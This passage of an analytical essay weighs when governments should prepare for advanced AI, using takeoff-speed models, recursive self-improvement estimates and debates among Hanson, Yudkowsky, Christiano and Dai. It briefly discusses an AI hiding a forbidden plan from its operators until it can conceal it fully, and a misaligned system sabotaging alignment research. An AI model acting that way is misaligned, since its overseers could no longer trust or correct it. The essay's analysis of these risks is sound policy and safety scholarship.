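The main objection to Bostrom's calculation is that it counts only people who are already alive. He acknowledges this and leaves the wider question for later work, but the choice largely determines the answer. If humanity's whole future counts, the deaths of people now alive during a delay matter far less than the chance of extinction, and the main reason to hurry is that something else might destroy humanity first. Suppose the risk from other causes is 0.1% a year. If the risk from AI again starts at 50% and research removes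 a tenth of what remains each year, the best delay grows from nine years to about 38, by which time the risk from launching has fallen to just under 1%.

Bostrom himself showed in a 2003 paper that very long delays could be right from this wider point of view. Even a calculation limited to existing people might account for some of the difference, because many of them care whether humanity survives after they die. Bostrom acknowledges that people can have such preferences, but his model counts only the length and quality of their own lives.

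## Fast takeoff and preparation without warning

The harm from a year's delay depends on s, the chance that the warning is too short to make up for a late start. If takeoff lasted only a few months, s would be close to 1, and governments would have to prepare before anything had visibly gone wrong. The main reason to think takeoff could be this fast is that AI companies are handing their own research over to AI.

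Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* classifies a takeoff as fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. A three-month takeoff is moderate on his scale but counts as fast here.

### How AI could speed up its own development

A few thousand people do the research behind the most advanced AI models. If AI systems could do every part of that job as well as the best of these researchers, a company could add researchers by running more copies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many. OpenAI alone can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. On a set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens for up to eight hours of work. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of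 about 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert AI would cost no more to run than today's systems.

These researchers would then improve the software behind AI, such as the training methods, data and code. With better software, the same computers can run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, so the next improvement comes sooner. New chips and data centres take years to build, but a company can use better software almost immediately, so this loop could run on computers it already has.

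Research also gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. The loop speeds up if the AI workforce grows fast enough to compensate, and fades if it doesn't. Economists express this balance as r, the returns to research effort. Each doubling of software quality takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

Chan and colleagues take their values from a study of three branches of AI research, whose central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. On the average of those figures, each doubling of software quality makes progress 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, which is about the recent pace, nine doublings take

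4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then progress is more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth at today's pace takes about five weeks.

The loop's average speedup is smaller than its final speedup. Nine doublings at a steady 4.5 months each would take about 40 months, and the loop completes them in a year and a half. But if the formula continued to hold, infinitely many more doublings would occur in the following seven weeks. Chan and colleagues point out that this is impossible, because some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. The formula is therefore a poor guide to where an acceleration would end, though it can help describe how one might begin.

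It can also be used to estimate warning time. With these figures, the pace after t months of full automation is 1 / (1 − t/19) times today's, so it doubles after nine and a half months and reaches ten times today's after about 17. If governments treat a doubled pace as their signal, and the point of no return comes at ten times, they have about seven and a half months of warning. Governments that need six months to decide and two years to prepare would then be ready almost two years after the point of no return.

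OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the company is aiming for a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*. If the loop started then and followed the formula, the pace would reach ten times today's in August 2029. The same governments would have to start deliberating in February 2027, 13 months before full automation. (The date is an ambition, and research could speed up well before AI takes over the last human task, which would bring both the signal and the deadline forward.)

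### The 2008 debate over a sudden takeoff

Economists and AI theorists argued about this loop long before AI could write useful code. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson debated it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at what later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. They used "foom" to mean a sudden takeoff.

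Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that makes tools for making better tools. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to take over most industries. He agreed that tools often improve one another, but said that these bursts of improvement usually end quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

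Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart foresaw what the tools would look like long before almost anyone else, but they never made his team radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few great ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

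Yudkowsky gave two reasons why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. One was what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. The other was that early gains make later gains easier. Engelbart's mouse makes a programmer a little faster but no cleverer, whereas an AI that is better at AI research is better at the work that produced it.

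Engelbart's failure is weaker evidence against a takeoff now than it was in 2008. The companies automating their research are large, and according to Chan and colleagues, they are investing more, as a share of the US economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Millions of AI systems doing research might also supply the thousands of small insights that Hanson thought only a large community could produce.

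Hanson also doubted that one competitor would pull far ahead, because leaked information and shared standards help others catch up. An acceleration would make even a small lead matter more. Suppose two companies follow the formula above, four months apart, and neither learns from the other. When the leader automates its research, its software is about 1.9 times as efficient as its rival's. Seventeen months later, it is about 18 times as efficient. Copying would narrow the gap, but the rival would have to copy much faster than companies do today.

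### Hanson's case for waiting

In a 2017 essay, Hanson argued that a sudden, local takeoff was still the main reason for society at large, as opposed to particular AI projects, to worry about AI risk. In such a takeoff, one initially small team and its AI become more powerful than the rest of the world combined within hours to months. He stressed that people can expect machines to become far smarter than humans, even soon, without expecting this kind of takeoff. The only other motive for worry he had noticed was a wish to keep all future generations under the present one's control, and he wasn't sure that problem was worth solving.

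Without a local takeoff, he expected AI to stay under control the way companies and governments mostly do. Those organizations are already more powerful than any individual, but law, competition, social norms and politics restrain them. He therefore thought people could mostly wait and deal with problems as they appeared.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, Hanson agreed that if a takeoff is sudden, people would have to act beforehand and, since they could not know the date, would have to act early. He thought a sudden takeoff unlikely because innovation is rarely "lumpy", meaning concentrated in a few big jumps. If AI is two centuries away on average and arrives in one jump that could come at any time, the chance is 0.5% every year, and Hanson thought even that was high enough to justify doing something. If it instead arrives through many small steps,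 it might take 10% more or less than 200 years, and the chance that it comes next year is practically zero.

His evidence was that the most cited papers account for a fairly small share of citations in every academic field, and that locomotives improved fairly smoothly from the nineteenth century on. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was a jump, but it looked to him no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing.

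The interviewers asked whether people should at least build up a field of AI safety researchers. Hanson asked them to imagine telling people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. He said a field is worth building only when it will be needed in roughly the time it takes to build. He estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. He also feared that early warnings would lead the public to see AI risk as a false alarm and take it less seriously once it was real.

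Hanson's test for when to build a field seems right, but its result depends almost entirely on when AI arrives. If a field takes 15 years to build and AI is a century away, there are 85 years to spare. If AI arrives at Ord's median date, about 11 years from now, a field started today would be ready four years too late.

Some of the evidence behind Hanson's date has changed since 2019. He said he would be very surprised to hear anyone with broad experience of AI say the field was almost there. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and they write that people should take seriously the possibility of fully automated AI research within a few years. That is the milestone that matters for the loop, though it is narrower than human-level AI.

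Other evidence still supports him. He had suggested measuring progress by how many US jobs machines take over. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. But an acceleration that began inside AI companies might not show up in such figures until late, because these companies use their newest systems internally first.

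The weaker part of Hanson's argument is the condition that the takeoff be local. The institutions he relies on need time to work. If a legislature takes two years to pass a law, it will be just as late when ten companies accelerate together as when one does. Rivals might still restrain each other, but courts and elections would not speed up. A sudden takeoff would therefore justify early preparation even if no single company got far ahead.

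### Whether anyone would recognise the signal

In 2017, Yudkowsky argued against waiting because there would be no "fire alarm" for AI, meaning no event before it arrives that makes everyone agree it is time to act. His argument doesn't depend on how fast takeoff is.

The comparison comes from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke began to fill a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Among students who were alone, 75% reacted, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Smoke is better evidence of fire than an alarm, because most alarms are false. But when an alarm sounds, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

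Yudkowsky also argued that experts' sense that a technology is far off is a poor guide to when it will arrive. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, two years before they flew. Enrico Fermi said in 1939 that he was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. If even the eventual inventors misjudge the timing, outsiders are less likely to get it right, because a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, not on the average knowledge in the field. Yudkowsky granted that people who said flight was decades away had once been right. His examples show that feeling a technology is far off is weak evidence that it is, but they give no reason to think that AI is close.

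At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two replied. One named a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other said that AI would not score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then between 50 and 60%, and within months another system reached as much as 70%. Yudkowsky took the silence as a sign that the panel's confidence about far longer periods was not based on any model of progress.

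Much of this has held up. He predicted that sceptics near the end would point out that no AI was writing computer science papers or holding a sensible conversation. AI systems now hold conversations. Chan and colleagues describe one that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. Forecasts are still inconsistent. In the survey that Yudkowsky cited, the median forecast for full automation was 44 or 121 years away, depending on whether the question mentioned tasks or occupations. In the latest survey, described above, a similar pair of questions gave dates 69 years apart.

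Yudkowsky was less right about embarrassment. Chan and colleagues published their paper on 28 September 2026 (Olson, 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*). Its authors include Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. The last three signed in a personal capacity (InfoCom, 2026, *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»*). People in such positions can evidently call for urgent preparation without waiting for an agreed signal. But Yudkowsky had allowed that the signs might become blatant very late, so nobody can tell whether this contradicts him until they know how late it is.

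Making a subject respectable is also easier than getting governments to act on it. Chan and colleagues say the world is not prepared enough given the stakes. In terms of the waiting rule, the signal may already have come, and the remaining delay is recognition lag.

People can also raise an alarm before everyone agrees on the danger. Astronomers notified the United Nations about asteroid 2024 YR4 because its probability of hitting Earth had passed a threshold they had chosen years earlier, even though they had no consensus that it would hit. Yudkowsky complained that nobody had proposed such a threshold for AI, along with a list of projects that should start only once it was passed. Governments could set one, but they would have to decide what to measure, and Chan and colleagues admit that even defining the start of an intelligence explosion precisely is an unsolved problem.

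### How strong the loop is now

AI companies are quickly automating their research and development. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, where the share of this work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Richard Socher's company Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

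AI could do a large share of research without speeding it up much. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would take 74% as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. At 50% it would be twice as fast, at 90% ten times and at 99% a hundred times. Most of the acceleration comes when the last few tasks are automated, so a government that watched only the pace of progress might notice little acceleration until automation was nearly complete.

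Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom work at the AI evaluation group METR, tried to calculate whether the loop can already sustain an acceleration without more people or computers. They measure AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency (the same capability for half the training computation) adds about 4.5 points. Research effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so the researchers assume that doubling effort eventually doubles efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain in capability at least doubles research effort, which is an increase of about 15% per point.

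The best available estimate is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, which is a gain of 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's own survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling would be about 4% a point. Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over those 16 points to reach the threshold.

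However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. Suppose productivity rose by only 10% over the first eight points, then climbed to four times its original level over the last eight. The average gain would still be 9% a point, but the recent gain would be more than 15% a point, enough to sustain the loop. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been growing, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They note that the share of OpenAI's research computing used to run AI for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months.

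Even a strong loop could run into obstacles:

- **Diminishing returns.** For two of the three branches of research behind the estimate of r, the 90% range includes values below 1. At an r of 0.9, each doubling would take about 7% longer than the last, and progress would slow down.
- **Computing power.** If larger models need proportionally larger experiments, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone cannot cause an explosion. Nobody outside the companies has the data to settle this.
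- **Slow steps.** Training a leading model can take three months or more, which is longer than the five weeks in which a year's progress is supposed to happen. Developers would have to keep improving a model they had already trained.
- **Uneven progress.** Suppose training has two stages that use the same amount of computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total falls only by about half, because the other stage hasn't changed.

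Some of these obstacles might only delay the loop. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that automating research can offset diminishing returns, partly because higher output pays for more research. A loop that has to wait for new revenue and new data centres would be slower, though. Cunningham and colleagues add that politics could stop the loop. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

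They also expect progress to accelerate first in narrow areas where a computer can check the work quickly, such as coding and mathematics. This might give governments a clear signal years before AI could do much damage in other fields, but it might give them very little time if narrow systems discovered a way to learn new skills as quickly as people do.

In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective computing power (hardware and better algorithms combined) would triple its pace by 2029, and skilled generalist forecasters gave 8%. In May 2026, *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) gave a chance of at least 60% that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because AI could be able to do all the research while a shortage of computing power kept the pace down. On these figures, a fast takeoff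 is far from certain but much too likely for governments to plan as if it could not happen.

### What would have to be ready

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in, because progress during an intelligence explosion would be faster than normal policymaking. The table lists their main proposals.

| Aim | What governments would need beforehand |
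|---|---|
| See the acceleration begin | Mandatory reports from AI companies on how much research AI does, how fast models improve and how staff oversee them, with outside auditors to check |
| Slow or stop it | Safety conditions for continuing, limits on how far capabilities may rise in a given period, and a way to pause particular work in data centres |
| Contain dangerous systems | Isolated networks for testing them and plans for responding to incidents |
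| Avoid conflict between states | Ways to verify agreements, channels for sharing news of incidents and rehearsals of a crisis |
| Cope with the effects | Emergency plans for job losses, instability and loss of control, medical defences against engineered diseases, and legal limits on governments' own use of AI |

AI could shorten some of this work. A company running millions of AI researchers could assign some of them to safety, and officials could use AI to analyse events and draft responses. That helps only if the company chooses to assign AI to safety and people can check the results. Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight of AI by AI an unsolved problem. In computer security, attack and defence might both speed up at roughly the same rate.

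Physical defences would still take time to deploy, even if AI could design them instantly. An instant design would have brought the first COVID-19 vaccine forward by only two days. Trials, manufacturing and injections would still take months, while AI might help an attacker design a virus that spreads by itself. The case for starting early is therefore strongest for equipment, factories and stockpiles, and for laws and treaties, which depend on negotiation.

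Some of these preparations are risky. Chan and colleagues warn that a government with the power to halt AI research could use it against every company except one it favours. An unnecessary halt would also delay medical and other benefits. Legislators can reduce these risks by deciding beforehand what evidence would trigger the power, who can challenge it in court and when it expires. These questions would be much harder to settle in an emergency.

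Hanson's objection that people cannot usefully prepare for a technology they don't yet understand applies to some proposals more than others. A detailed safety standard written now might fit the wrong kind of system. Reporting rules and emergency plans are useful under most scenarios, and other policy researchers have looked for such measures. In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) describes 23 "low-regret" proposals from the think tank IFP for dealing with automated AI research. Clark reports in *Import AI 473* that RAND advises the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open, because so much about the path of takeoff is unknown.

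Reporting should probably come first, since it would help governments decide when to use the other measures. To estimate r properly, they need to know how companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers, and only the companies have those figures. Reports would also lengthen the warning. In the earlier example, a government that waited for the pace to double had seven and a half months. If it had treated full automation as the signal, it would have had 17 months. That is still too short for two years of preparation, but long enough to activate an existing plan.

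## Slow takeoff and the case for waiting

If takeoff lasts for years, people can see early AI systems cause problems and respond before the most dangerous systems exist. This lowers s, the chance that the warning is too short to make up for a late start, and weakens the case for preparing now. How much the case weakens depends on whether people would notice the early problems and could finish preparing in the time left.

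### Christiano's argument for early signs

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for a slow takeoff in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds". He reasoned that a worse version of a machine is usually easier to build than a better one, and that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would still have most of its effects. He therefore expected companies to build the worse version first, and AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. By the same logic, people would probably encounter AI that deceives them clumsily before AI that does it well.

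Christiano turned this into a prediction about the world economy. Output now doubles about every 25 years, as the blogger Scott Alexander notes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In a slow takeoff, it doubles in four years before it first doubles in one year, and in eight years before it first doubles in two years. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% today, so it would be hard to overlook.

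Suppose successive doublings take eight, four, two and one years, and the point of no return comes when the one-year doubling begins. Governments that act at the end of the eight-year doubling have six years of warning, just enough for a year of deliberation and five years of preparation. If they wait until the end of the four-year doubling, they have two years of warning and will be ready four years too late.

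Christiano expected a slow takeoff to give researchers time to try different approaches to safety and policymakers time to understand AI. But he thought the whole process would take only a few years, and that people could easily fail unless they had prepared in advance.

A later model by the researcher Tom Davidson predicts a takeoff of similar length. He measured takeoff from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, his best guess was that training the more capable AI would take 10,000 times as much effective computing power. According to Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson expected takeoff to last about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but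 too steep to ski down.

Crossing the gap in three years doesn't require a dramatic acceleration. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that effective computing power for training was growing more than tenfold a year, or more than thirtyfold including improvements developers make after the main training run. A 10,000-fold increase takes four years at tenfold growth and two years and eight months at thirtyfold. The size of the gap is a guess, but tenfold growth would cross one a hundred times larger in six years.

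### Whether people would notice

Yudkowsky debated these arguments with Christiano in 2021. One of his objections was that early AI might barely affect the economy, since regulators can keep products such as self-driving cars off the roads for years. A dangerous AI, he argued, would not need anyone's approval. He said AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car.

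Another objection concerns AI that hides what it is doing. A system that expects to hide 95% of a forbidden plan has a reason not to try it, because its operators would notice the rest, but a system that is certain of hiding everything has no such reason. The weaker system would therefore behave well, and its operators might take this as evidence that their methods work. The early version of the problem would then give them no warning, and might even falsely reassure them.

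Yudkowsky also doubted that abilities always grow in small steps. Chimpanzees have brains about a third the size of ours but almost no technology. Seven million years separate chimps from humans, a small part of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. Alexander worked out that the same fraction of the history of AI is about one year, so a similar jump in AI could take about that long. Christiano replied that evolution was never selecting chimps for their ability to invent things, so a small change could greatly improve that ability. AI companies, he argued, are always looking for useful abilities and would quickly adopt any easy change that made a product ten times better.

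Christiano's reply seems right about the pace of progress, but it doesn't answer the objections about regulation and concealment, which are about what people would see. Visible danger also doesn't guarantee a response. Yudkowsky pointed out that during the COVID-19 pandemic, governments did not rush to build more vaccine factories once rich countries had most of the doses they needed.

According to Alexander, Christiano still put the probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three. Suppose the warning is always too short in a fast takeoff and too short one time in ten in a slow one. Then s is 0.4, which is above the break-even value of one in three in the earlier illustration. On those numbers society should start now, even though a slow takeoff is twice as likely as a fast one.

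### Google DeepMind's assumption of continuity

Google DeepMind has built its safety plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the expectation that problems will appear gradually. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe the plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, where they take AGI to mean AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of mental tasks. For most risks of a new technology, they favour releasing it in stages and fixing problems as they arise, because premature rules often backfire. They reject this approach for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. For example, scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and had to rule that out by theoretical analysis beforehand.

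They compromise by working now on risks that foreseeable systems could pose and deferring more speculative ones until there is better evidence. The deferred risks are those from AI that edits its own internal parameters, AI whose goals drift as it learns during use, and the unknown abilities of superintelligence. Waiting is safe only if the evidence arrives early enough to act on. They therefore assume "approximate continuity", meaning that AI's general abilities will not jump sharply unless computing power, data or research effort also does.

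Shah and colleagues cite a study that predicted scores on broad tests to within 20 percentage points after a tenfold increase in computing power. On individual tasks, they found only a few cases in which performance jumped from chance level to above 90%, and the two they describe each involved roughly ten times as much computing power. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also judges large jumps in technology to be rare, but it excludes cases in which something starts to work at all, which must happen once for every ability. An AI's first success at a dangerous task would be one of these cases, so the low rate of jumps is only weak reassurance about it.

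The DeepMind plan can handle jumps in AI capability that are moderate, rare or confined to a single skill. A jump in one skill is manageable because an AI would need several others to carry out a complex harmful plan. If jumps were large, frequent and general, developers would have to guard against abilities far beyond those of any existing system, and Shah and colleagues think adequate protection would eventually become impractical. The risks the plan defers could also arrive before anyone had started work on them.

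Even if the assumption holds, it doesn't guarantee any particular amount of time. Suppose an ability becomes dangerous once effective computing power has grown tenfold since its first signs. If computing power grows tenfold a year, developers have a year of warning. If AI speeds up this growth by a factor of ten, they have about five weeks, although a chart of ability against computing power would look the same.

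Shah and colleagues accept this, and want AI to do much of the safety research so that the research speeds up too. They also concentrate on "anytime" measures, which a company could quickly add to the systems it already builds. That shortens preparation time inside the company but does much less for legislators and regulators, whose work the plan mostly leaves out.

Evidence about a deferred risk can also change quickly. Shah and colleagues put off work on goal drift partly because AI was poor at learning new skills during use. They cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, and said developers should keep monitoring this ability. Scores on the original version have risen greatly since its release. These gains weaken one of the reasons for putting off the work, though they don't show that an AI's goals will drift.

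### Hanson and Wei Dai on when to wait

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, replied in 2019 to Hanson's 2017 essay with reasons for urgency that apply even if takeoff is gradual. People might lose their property rights once AI became far more capable than humans, even if no single system dominated. AI's share of the economy might grow slowly relative to the speed at which AIs think, but still quickly for humans. More capable systems might also learn to manipulate people who had no equally capable, aligned AI to protect them.

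Dai also argued that alignment would make AI more expensive to design and run, so aligned systems might never catch up if developers released unaligned ones first. A commenter objected that an uncontrollable AI is no use to anyone, so developers have to make their products controllable anyway. The commenter granted, though, that giving AI the right values is a different and probably much harder problem.

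Hanson answered that people will know more later, and that resources saved today can grow much larger by then. Both are reasons to wait if there will be warning of the problem. He added that waiting makes sense even if events move fast, as long as the warning is long enough and people can move resources to the problem in time. This is the waiting rule in words. If nobody reacts to the warning, waiting can fail in a slow takeoff as easily as in a fast one.

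Dai accepted this framing. He said that deciding when to start depends on how hard the problem is, which warning sign would leave enough time to solve it, and how much better people's tools will be later. But he thought the right sign might already have passed. Hanson said that human-level AI wasn't remotely close, and that for now a few people should track the problem and alert everyone else if it approached. He distrusted calls for more than that, because researchers in most fields want more money for their own work.

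Dai then quoted Christiano, who put the chance that AI would make human labour obsolete at about 15% within ten years and 35% within 20. Hanson called these "crazy extreme predictions" and said he would happily bet against them. Dai asked what probability would be high enough to justify substantial work. A 15% chance over ten years averages 1.5% a year. With the earlier loss of 100 and saving of 1, the formula for the cost of delay favours starting if s is above two in three. Someone could accept Christiano's forecast and still wait if they were fairly confident of a usable warning. Christiano was less comfortable with waiting because he thought people might lose the chance to prevent disaster a year or two before human labour became obsolete.

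One of Dai's reasons did not depend on when AI arrives. He thought the safest ways to align AI would require answers to hard philosophical problems, which might take a century or more even if people began immediately. If they took a century, work that started after a clear ten-year warning would finish 90 years too late. Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much, and expected useful work to become possible once people could see what the systems looked like. Dai replied that people could do both kinds of work.

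Dai's point is a good objection to relying on a warning, but it does less to show that an early start would succeed. If AI is 11 years away, as in Ord's median forecast, philosophical work that takes a century will be unfinished whether it starts now or later. Dai also concluded, more practically, that people should look now for approaches that would be just as safe without the philosophy. That search could produce something useful in a decade.

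Another commenter drew a different conclusion from Hanson's premise. Suppose fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely, and a slow one would attract ten times as much funding once the danger became visible. Work on the fast scenario should then come first, because the slow one will get plenty of help later. In Cotton-Barratt's first model, if the two scenarios are equally likely and total work on them differs tenfold, an extra unit of work is ten times as valuable when aimed at the fast scenario.

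### Whether more people can replace lost time

Hanson's advice to wait assumes that "solving problems is mostly a matter of total resources devoted, not time devoted." If he is right, 1,000 researchers can do in two years what 100 can do in 20, and a late start matters little as long as enough people join.

Several readers disagreed, and one suggested a rule from software development. He guessed that a project's output equals the time spent multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers, because people can divide a program into only so many independent parts. Ten programmers working for 20 years would then produce as much as 1,000 working for six years and eight months. To match that output, a project started five years before the deadline would need 10,000 programmers, and one started two years before would need ten billion, more than the world's population.

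Hanson's premise works better when a problem needs a single breakthrough and many teams can look for it separately. A commenter gave public-key encryption as an example, in contrast to the Moon landing. If each team has a 5% chance of success every year, 20 teams working for one year are as likely to find the answer as one team working for 20 years (64%). This assumes that the teams don't all make the same mistake and that one year is long enough for any of them to finish.

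General relativity is a harder case for him. One reader argued that fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein, and that fifty Einsteins would not have finished 50 times as fast. Another noted that some sciences had received a thousand times the resources without moving a thousand times as quickly. Part of the reason may be that newcomers to a specialised field need years of training before they can contribute, which delays the effect of a sudden increase in funding.

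Finding a solution is only part of preparing, because every group with a large enough computer would also have to understand and use it. Evolution and plate tectonics took decades to win wide acceptance, and the evidence persuaded some people sooner than others. Vaccines and new encryption methods were also slow to reach everyone who needed them.

The premise seems about right for searches that many teams can run in parallel and wrong for work that builds on itself or has to spread. AI labour could change this for research. Under the programmer's rule, even a million workers would need more than three years to match ten people working for 20 years, but the rule describes people who struggle to coordinate, and copies of one AI might coordinate better.

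### What could wait for aligned AI

The prospect of so much AI labour suggests another reason to wait. The argument is that only alignment is worth working on now, because a misaligned superintelligence will take over and no other preparation will matter, while an aligned one can solve the remaining problems far better than people can today.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept the case for waiting on some problems. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching for drugs by hand mainly helps patients who fall ill before then. Nanotechnology will probably come late enough for AI to handle most of the preparation. But they describe three conditions under which people cannot leave a problem to later AI.

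**The problem arrives too early for later AI to help.** A small group might use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country or an AI company. More capable AI could not then restore the balance of power, because the group would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger probably comes before the danger of an AI takeover, since it is easier for AI to help powerful people seize control than to seize it for itself against everyone's will.

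**The chance to solve it disappears.** The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's power and resources to a one-in-five chance of having all of them. While neither knows who will build superintelligence first, both have a reason to promise to share. After one of them has won, the winner no longer does. A government that waited to see who was winning would be waiting for the event that makes the deal impossible. Its warning time would be zero, however slow the takeoff. (MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such a promise credible would be very difficult.)

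Preparation takes too long to put off. New treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not greatly shorten that. Political leaders usually serve terms of several years. If people remain in charge, they also need time to learn enough to make good decisions, which they may not have once events speed up.

People can sometimes postpone the problem instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a temporary international agreement not to send spacecraft to settle other star systems, so that society can use superintelligence to decide how to govern settlement before anyone begins. This delays the point of no return rather than reducing the time needed to prepare. Countries would still have to reach the agreement in time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect them to negotiate major new rules for outer space by around 2027, and the last significant treaty has lasted nearly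 60 years.

Leaving work to AI also assumes that officials will be able to use it and willing to listen to its advice. Civil servants in Britain and the United States cannot easily use the best public models for sensitive work, and politicians often choose advisers for their loyalty. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to change their purchasing and security rules and train staff early. They think that getting useful AI help even a few months sooner could matter enormously when progress is very fast.

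Alignment research is the hardest task to hand over to AI. Shah and colleagues hope that aligned AI will help align its successors, but a misaligned system could sabotage this research, and people might not be able to check the results. The more work people plan to leave to AI, the more important it is to solve these problems first.

### Preparation times compared with takeoff

Published estimates of how long AI preparations take are mostly vague. Shah and colleagues say that foundational safety research could take many years. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that treaties take years, and that replacing a political leader or chief executive takes months to years. Legislation has a clearer precedent in the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and which entered into force in August 2024, with many of its duties due to apply later. The estimate for replacing encryption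 is based on past replacements.

The table shows when each preparation would have to begin, relative to the start of takeoff. It assumes that people recognise takeoff on its first day, decide immediately and can still act until its last day.

| Preparation | Time needed | One-year takeoff | Three-year takeoff | Ten-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational safety research | Could take many years | Years before | Probably years before | Might fit within it |
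| Treaty or new international institution | Years | Before | Might fit within it | Probably fits |
| Major AI law | 3 years 3 months | 2 years 3 months before | 3 months before | Fits, with 6 years 9 months to spare |
| New political leader or chief executive | Months to years | Might fit within it | Probably fits | Fits |
| New encryption in most organisations | 10 to 20 years | 9 to 19 years before | 7 to 17 years before | Up to 10 years before |

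These results are too favourable to waiting. Suppose governments recognise takeoff when it is a quarter over and then need a year to decide. A one-year takeoff ends before they have decided. A three-year takeoff leaves them 15 months, which might be enough to replace a chief executive but is less than half the time the AI Act took. A ten-year takeoff leaves six and a half years, which is enough for the AI Act but not for the encryption. If the point of no return came halfway through the ten years, they would have only 18 months.

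A law might also be out of date by the time it took effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it likely that advanced AI will bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. At ten times the usual pace, about 32 years' worth of new technology would appear during the three years and three months that a law might take to pass. A rule about particular systems would probably be obsolete by then, but one that gave a regulator the power to respond might still work.

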